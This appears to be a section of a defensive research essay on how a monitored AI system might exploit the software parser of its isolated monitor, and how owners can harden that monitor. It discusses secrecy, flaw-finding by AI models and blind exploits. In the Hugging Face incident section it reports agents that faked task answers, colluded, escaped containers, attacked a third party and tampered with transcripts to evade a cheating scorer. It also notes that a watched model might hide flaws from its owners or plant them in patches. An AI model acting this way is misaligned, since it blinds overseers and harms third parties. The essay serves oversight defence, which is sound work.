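Keeping the monitor's software secret is a useful addition to address randomization but a poor substitute for it. Suppose the watched system has narrowed the software down to 20 equally likely versions and has an exploit for each. It can send all 20, and even if the parser shuts down for good after ten crashes, the attack has a 50% chance of success. With the same limit, the chance of guessing a 16-bit address is 1 in 6,500. If the attacker has to guess both the version and the address, the chance falls to about 1 in 131,000.

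### The case against it

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. The usual reason for following Kerckhoffs's principle is that people can replace a leaked key in minutes, while a new system may take years to design and introduce.

A monitor's software is more like a cipher's design than its key, because the owners may need weeks to replace it if the watched system learns which collector the monitor runs. They may also never find out that the secret has leaked. Secrecy limits who can examine the software for flaws, and may lead the owners to put off updates. Gashi and colleagues likewise considered secrecy about the design of their motor controller "not a viable option", because attackers could read the documentation of its standard parts, or buy a controller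 and take it apart.

Kerckhoffs's principle means that the monitor should be safe even if attackers know what software it runs, though owners can still keep that secret. This seems the right standard here, because the secret could leak in several ways that a diode does not prevent.

Documentation is the most obvious way to learn what software the monitor runs. The sending side has to know what format the receiving side expects, and its configuration files may name the product. An AI agent that works on a company's code may also be able to read its installation scripts, internal manuals and purchase records. The owners can restrict access to these, but someone has to find them all first.

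Training data is harder to control. A model may have learned about common monitoring products from public manuals, source code and security advisories, and about its own developer's choices from blog posts or conference talks. It may know more if the developer trained it on internal documents. Even without a leak, it could make a good guess about which software the monitor uses. Oligo's list of Fluent Bit users includes AI labs, so a model that had read the list might try Fluent Bit first. Owners cannot take back what a model has learned, but they can switch to different software.

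An attacker may not need to know which product a monitor runs, because many programs use the same few open-source libraries to decompress data, read XML or decode images. A flaw in one of those libraries may work against every program that uses it. Shared libraries also weaken N-version parsing, since three collectors from three companies are not independent if they all pass compressed records to the same library. Owners should compare which libraries the products use before paying for a second one.

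Keeping the source code private does not help much if the attacker can get a compiled copy, since AI systems can now find flaws in compiled programs. A parser that the owners wrote themselves and never distributed is harder to study, because a sender behind a diode cannot obtain a copy or watch it respond. But few people will have tested it, so it may have undiscovered flaws. The owners can reduce that risk by generating the parser from a strict schema with a verified tool. They would then rely mainly on the proof and lose little if the code leaked.

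Owners who have several good parsers can also pick one at random each day. This makes part of the secret more like a key, because a leaked choice soon goes out of date. The sender can still try an exploit for one parser every day until that parser is picked, so the random choice helps only if each failed attempt raises an alarm.

Defenders can also test how well they have kept the monitor's software secret. In AI oversight, they could give a separate copy of the watched model the same documents and tools, and ask it to work out what the monitor runs. If it can, they should assume that the watched system knows as well. A failure is weaker evidence that the secret is safe, because the copy may not have tried its best.

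## Whether a monitored AI system could exploit its monitor

In earlier sections, the attacker behind a hostile record could be anyone who controlled worker-07. If an AI agent runs on that machine, the agent itself could be the attacker, and nobody would have to break in first. To exploit its monitor, the AI system would have to do five things:

1. find an exploitable flaw in the kind of software that monitors use
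2. know or guess that its own monitor runs that software
3. get the right bytes to the flawed code
4. succeed without seeing the result
5. choose to try

Owners can prevent the attack by reliably blocking any one of these five. But multiplying five separate probability estimates together would probably understate the risk, because a system that is good at finding flaws is likely also good at guessing what software its monitor runs.

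As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI system exploiting its monitor's parser. This is only mildly reassuring, since AI systems have had the necessary skill for only a short time, and a successful attack could erase the record of itself.

### Finding a flaw

The evidence is strongest for the first condition. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. To test the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*) put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code and ran the program to test for suspected vulnerabilities. To save effort, it first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely the file was to contain interesting bugs.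 Their example of a 5 is code that parses raw data from the internet, so a similar search of a monitor would start with its parsers.

Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. In another test, on roughly 7,000 entry points to open-source programs, it took full control of ten fully patched targets, which two earlier Claude models had never done.

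The model did not always need source code to find flaws. Given only the compiled version of a closed-source program, it reconstructed plausible source code, searched that code for flaws and checked them against the compiled program. Carlini and colleagues used this method to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

Memory-safe code did better, but Mythos Preview still found a flaw in the unsafe code of an otherwise memory-safe program that runs virtual machines. A hostile virtual machine could use the flaw to write outside its own memory on the host. The model could not turn this into a working exploit, but it could easily have used the flaw to crash the host.

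Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was not impressed by the model. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he describes a May 2026 report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl.

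Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence in June, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits for known flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Published serious flaws at 21 notable organizations rose in May to 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws.

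These doubts about how far Mythos Preview surpassed other models do not help a monitor's owners much. If older and cheaper models can also find serious flaws, more AI systems meet the first condition. Stenberg agrees that modern AI tools find flaws far better than traditional code analysers. Newer models are also stronger, as Claude Mythos 5.2's results in the test on 21 known logic bugs showed.

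The curl result is more encouraging about defence. The report found no memory-safety flaws and credited the limits that curl's developers had put on buffers, numbers and reply sizes throughout the code. A log collector written with the same care might resist exploits equally well.

### Reported, confirmed and patched

Anthropic has used Claude to search open-source software on a large scale, partly under a programme named Project Glasswing. The headline totals need care, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anybody has checked it. The counts that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November were:

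| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Not all of the reported findings have been confirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

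The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, which partly answers an early objection. In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model raised false alarms. But the firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

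Claude's severity ratings look inflated. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Anthropic has since updated both, but outsiders still cannot check most of the findings because Anthropic withholds details until maintainers have had time to fix the flaws.

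An attacker needs only one good flaw, so even a heavily discounted total is bad news for monitors that rely on open-source software.

### AI-found flaws in monitoring software

Some of the flaws are in programs that a monitor might well run. Anthropic lists seven flaws in Wireshark, rated medium or low, five of them in code that reads captured traffic or files. It also lists three in ClamAV, a virus scanner, all rated high and all in the code that unpacks compressed files. A monitor would run that code on any captured file it scanned.

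Two more vulnerabilities, both rated high, are in Suricata, whose developers had already attributed an unusual number of bug reports in May to AI. Both are use-after-free bugs. The entry for one places it in a Rust source file, so the cause is presumably unsafe code or a mistake in the interface between Rust and C.

People directed these searches, and the model had the source code and could run the program without restriction. The searches show that AI can find memory flaws in monitoring tools, but nobody has shown that an AI system could exploit these flaws through a one-way link.

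### Knowing the monitor and shaping what it reads

A model could learn what software its monitor runs from documentation and training data (see the previous section). Nobody seems to have published a test of how well models can work this out.

The best evidence is indirect and comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They were taking a test of hacking skill and tried to find out how an automated scorer would judge them. From a paper about the test, they inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI was not using such a scorer. Several agents then left scripts on their own machines to report on the scorer when it arrived, and after days of effort one script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A monitor at the far end of a diode never accesses the agent's machine,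 so it would not have triggered such a script. The agents' mistaken inference about the scorer suggests that secrecy can mislead even a large and determined group.

The third condition depends on which part of the record the AI system controls. An agent that writes a log message chooses its text, but an ordinary logging library adds the quotation marks, escapes the special characters and calculates any lengths. The agent can therefore send hostile text through this library but not a wrong length. But an agent that can run code can put any bytes in a captured file. In the 15-byte record from the section on schemas, an agent might control little more than the number of files it reads.

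An agent that takes over the logging software controls the whole record. The July agents came close. They broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. The resulting transcripts were false but well formed. If the software that writes the telemetry runs on a separate machine, an agent must also break into that machine before it can send malformed records.

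The agent also has to prepare the exploit somewhere. If it downloads a log collector and crashes it a thousand times, this activity should appear in the telemetry before the agent has an exploit that could stop the monitor from reporting it. Owners can set an alarm for this activity, but an agent that does security research may have a legitimate reason for it. An agent would need little preparation if it could reproduce a published exploit from memory or get one from a human accomplice.

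### Exploits without a reply

The published results favour defenders most on the fourth condition. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that a sender could trigger many of them from another machine. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit any of these remotely.

It did take over Linux many times from an ordinary user account on the same machine. It often used one flaw to read the kernel's memory and learn its layout, and another to change that memory. A sender behind a diode cannot see what the first flaw reveals, so its exploit would have to use that information on the target itself, as FORCEDENTRY did.

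Mythos Preview's best-known remote attack was on the FreeBSD operating system. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server and wrote an exploit that gave complete control, with no human help after the first request. But FreeBSD does not randomize its kernel's address, and the model got other details it needed from the server's reply to an ordinary query. Without that reply, it might have had to try about four billion possibilities.

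Carlini and colleagues expect models to wear down defences that only make an attack tedious, whereas address randomization remains a hard barrier.

Other tests provide less evidence about blind attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Those simulations let the model explore a network and react to what it found. No published test seems to measure whether a model can write a working exploit for a machine it has never been able to observe.

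This condition also gives little protection against flaws that an attacker can exploit without knowing memory addresses, such as path traversal. Mythos Preview found logic flaws as well, including ways to log in without a password.

### Whether it would try

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest public evidence that AI agents will sometimes attack systems nobody asked them to attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside the scope of their task. The agents got in mainly by uploading a data file to Hugging Face. A server that read the file returned unrelated files of its own, and the agents later ran their own code on Hugging Face's machines.

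This was a parser attack by AI agents, but on a third party's server that responded to each attempt. The agents' motive is more relevant to monitors than the attack itself. Many had impossible tasks and had worked out how to fake the answers, but thought a scorer reading their transcripts would catch them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts.

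A scorer that reads transcripts to catch cheating is a monitor, so these agents were trying to deceive what they believed was their monitor. Some also looked for ways to interfere with the scoring program. One prepared an attempt, then abandoned it because it might have made the agent fail its task. That plan seems to have depended on the scorer using a tool inside the agent's container, not on a flaw in a parser.

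The test conditions were unusual. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible, and every task was about exploiting software. OpenAI had turned off some cyber safeguards for the test, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that it did not intend to release. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and may have missed things. An agent doing routine office work might never behave like this. But the incident shows that an AI system can attack its monitor without trying to escape human control. It may only be trying to get a good score and treat the monitor as an obstacle.

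Later models may be less inclined to cross such boundaries. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Using a password left within reach is much easier than exploiting a parser, and a model might do one but not the other. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low rate is less reassuring for a company that runs many thousands of agents, since one successful exploit could disable the monitor for all of them.

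### Searching the monitor's code first

The monitor's owners can use the same models to look for flaws before a watched system does. They have the source code, the exact version and the real settings, and they can crash a test copy as often as they like without setting off an alarm. They don't need to write an exploit, because a crash is enough reason to fix the code. The watched system has to find a flaw and turn it into a blind exploit, all without being noticed.

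A simple model shows how much repeated searching can help. Suppose a parser has four exploitable flaws, and any one search has an even chance of finding each of them. The owners run $k$ searches and fix a share $f$ of the flaws they find. The chance that a given flaw is still there afterwards is

$$r = 1 - f\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k\right)$$

and an attacker who then makes one search finds at least one remaining flaw with probability

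$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{r}{2}\right)^4$$

The table compares owners who fix everything they find with owners who fix 12%, the share of Anthropic's reported findings that were known to be patched by November:

| Searches by the owners | Attacker's chance if they fix everything | Attacker's chance if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 68% | 92% |
| 5 | 6% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 90% |

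Real searches for flaws are not independent, because a model that misses a flaw once may keep missing it. The owners may also have searched with an older model than the one they are now watching. They should search again whenever they deploy a stronger model, preferably before it starts work. Searching with several different models should also help.

The strongest model available for finding flaws in the monitor may be the monitored system itself. If the owners ask a copy of it to search the monitor's code, it might leave out the flaw that would be most useful in an attack. They can plant a few realistic flaws and check whether the copy reports them, though it might recognize that they were planted. They should also keep the code and the search results out of the system's training data, because these could teach later versions how to attack the monitor.

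Owners are in the best position if they wrote the parser themselves, because they can fix it without waiting for anyone else and can keep the fix private. Anthropic says that businesses used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, faster than open-source projects did, largely because they were fixing their own code. Schneier and Lie expect models to be weaker on unusual, custom-built software unless an expert guides them. The owners can supply that expertise, which the monitored system may lack.

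### When slow patching helps the attacker

Most monitors contain a lot of third-party code, and their owners depend on overworked maintainers to fix flaws in it. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, warned in May that sorting through AI-written reports could delay fixes. By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A low number was expected because the reports were recent, but by November only about one in eight of the reported flaws, counting all severities, had been patched.

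A published fix creates a different danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave the AI model Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One took half a day and cost less than $1,000. These exploits ran on the machine they attacked, so attacking over a one-way link, without feedback, would be harder. Cimpanu reports that human attackers began exploiting a flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, two days after the fix came out.

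An isolated monitor is likely to get fixes late because it has no internet connection, so somebody has to test each update and carry it in. If the owners update it every 90 days, fixes arrive an average of 45 days after publication. Throughout that time, a monitored system that can read public code repositories may have access to details of the flaw. When AI finds a flaw and the maintainers fix it, everyone who updates promptly is safer, but a monitor that is updated late may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw.

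Its owners can do several things besides updating more often:

- They can remove parsers they do not need. One of the Wireshark flaws was in the code for Z39.50, a protocol for searching library catalogues, which few monitors have any reason to read.
- When a flaw becomes public, they can tighten the schema or the checking circuit to reject the records that trigger it. This may be quicker than replacing the parser.
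- If neither is possible, they can stop accepting the affected kind of telemetry, or withdraw the watched system's riskier permissions, until the fix is in place.
- They can patch their own copy of an open-source collector before reporting the flaw, so that the public fix reveals nothing useful against their monitor.

An attacker can also reach the monitor through its updates. An update delivered on a disk or over a second one-way link is another input the monitor has to parse, so the owners should check its digital signature with a small, simple program before anything else opens it. The signature shows only who approved the update, not whether the code is safe. AI systems now write many patches, and a monitored system that wrote one for its own monitor could deliberately include a flaw. A person or a different model should therefore write the monitor's patches, or at least review them.
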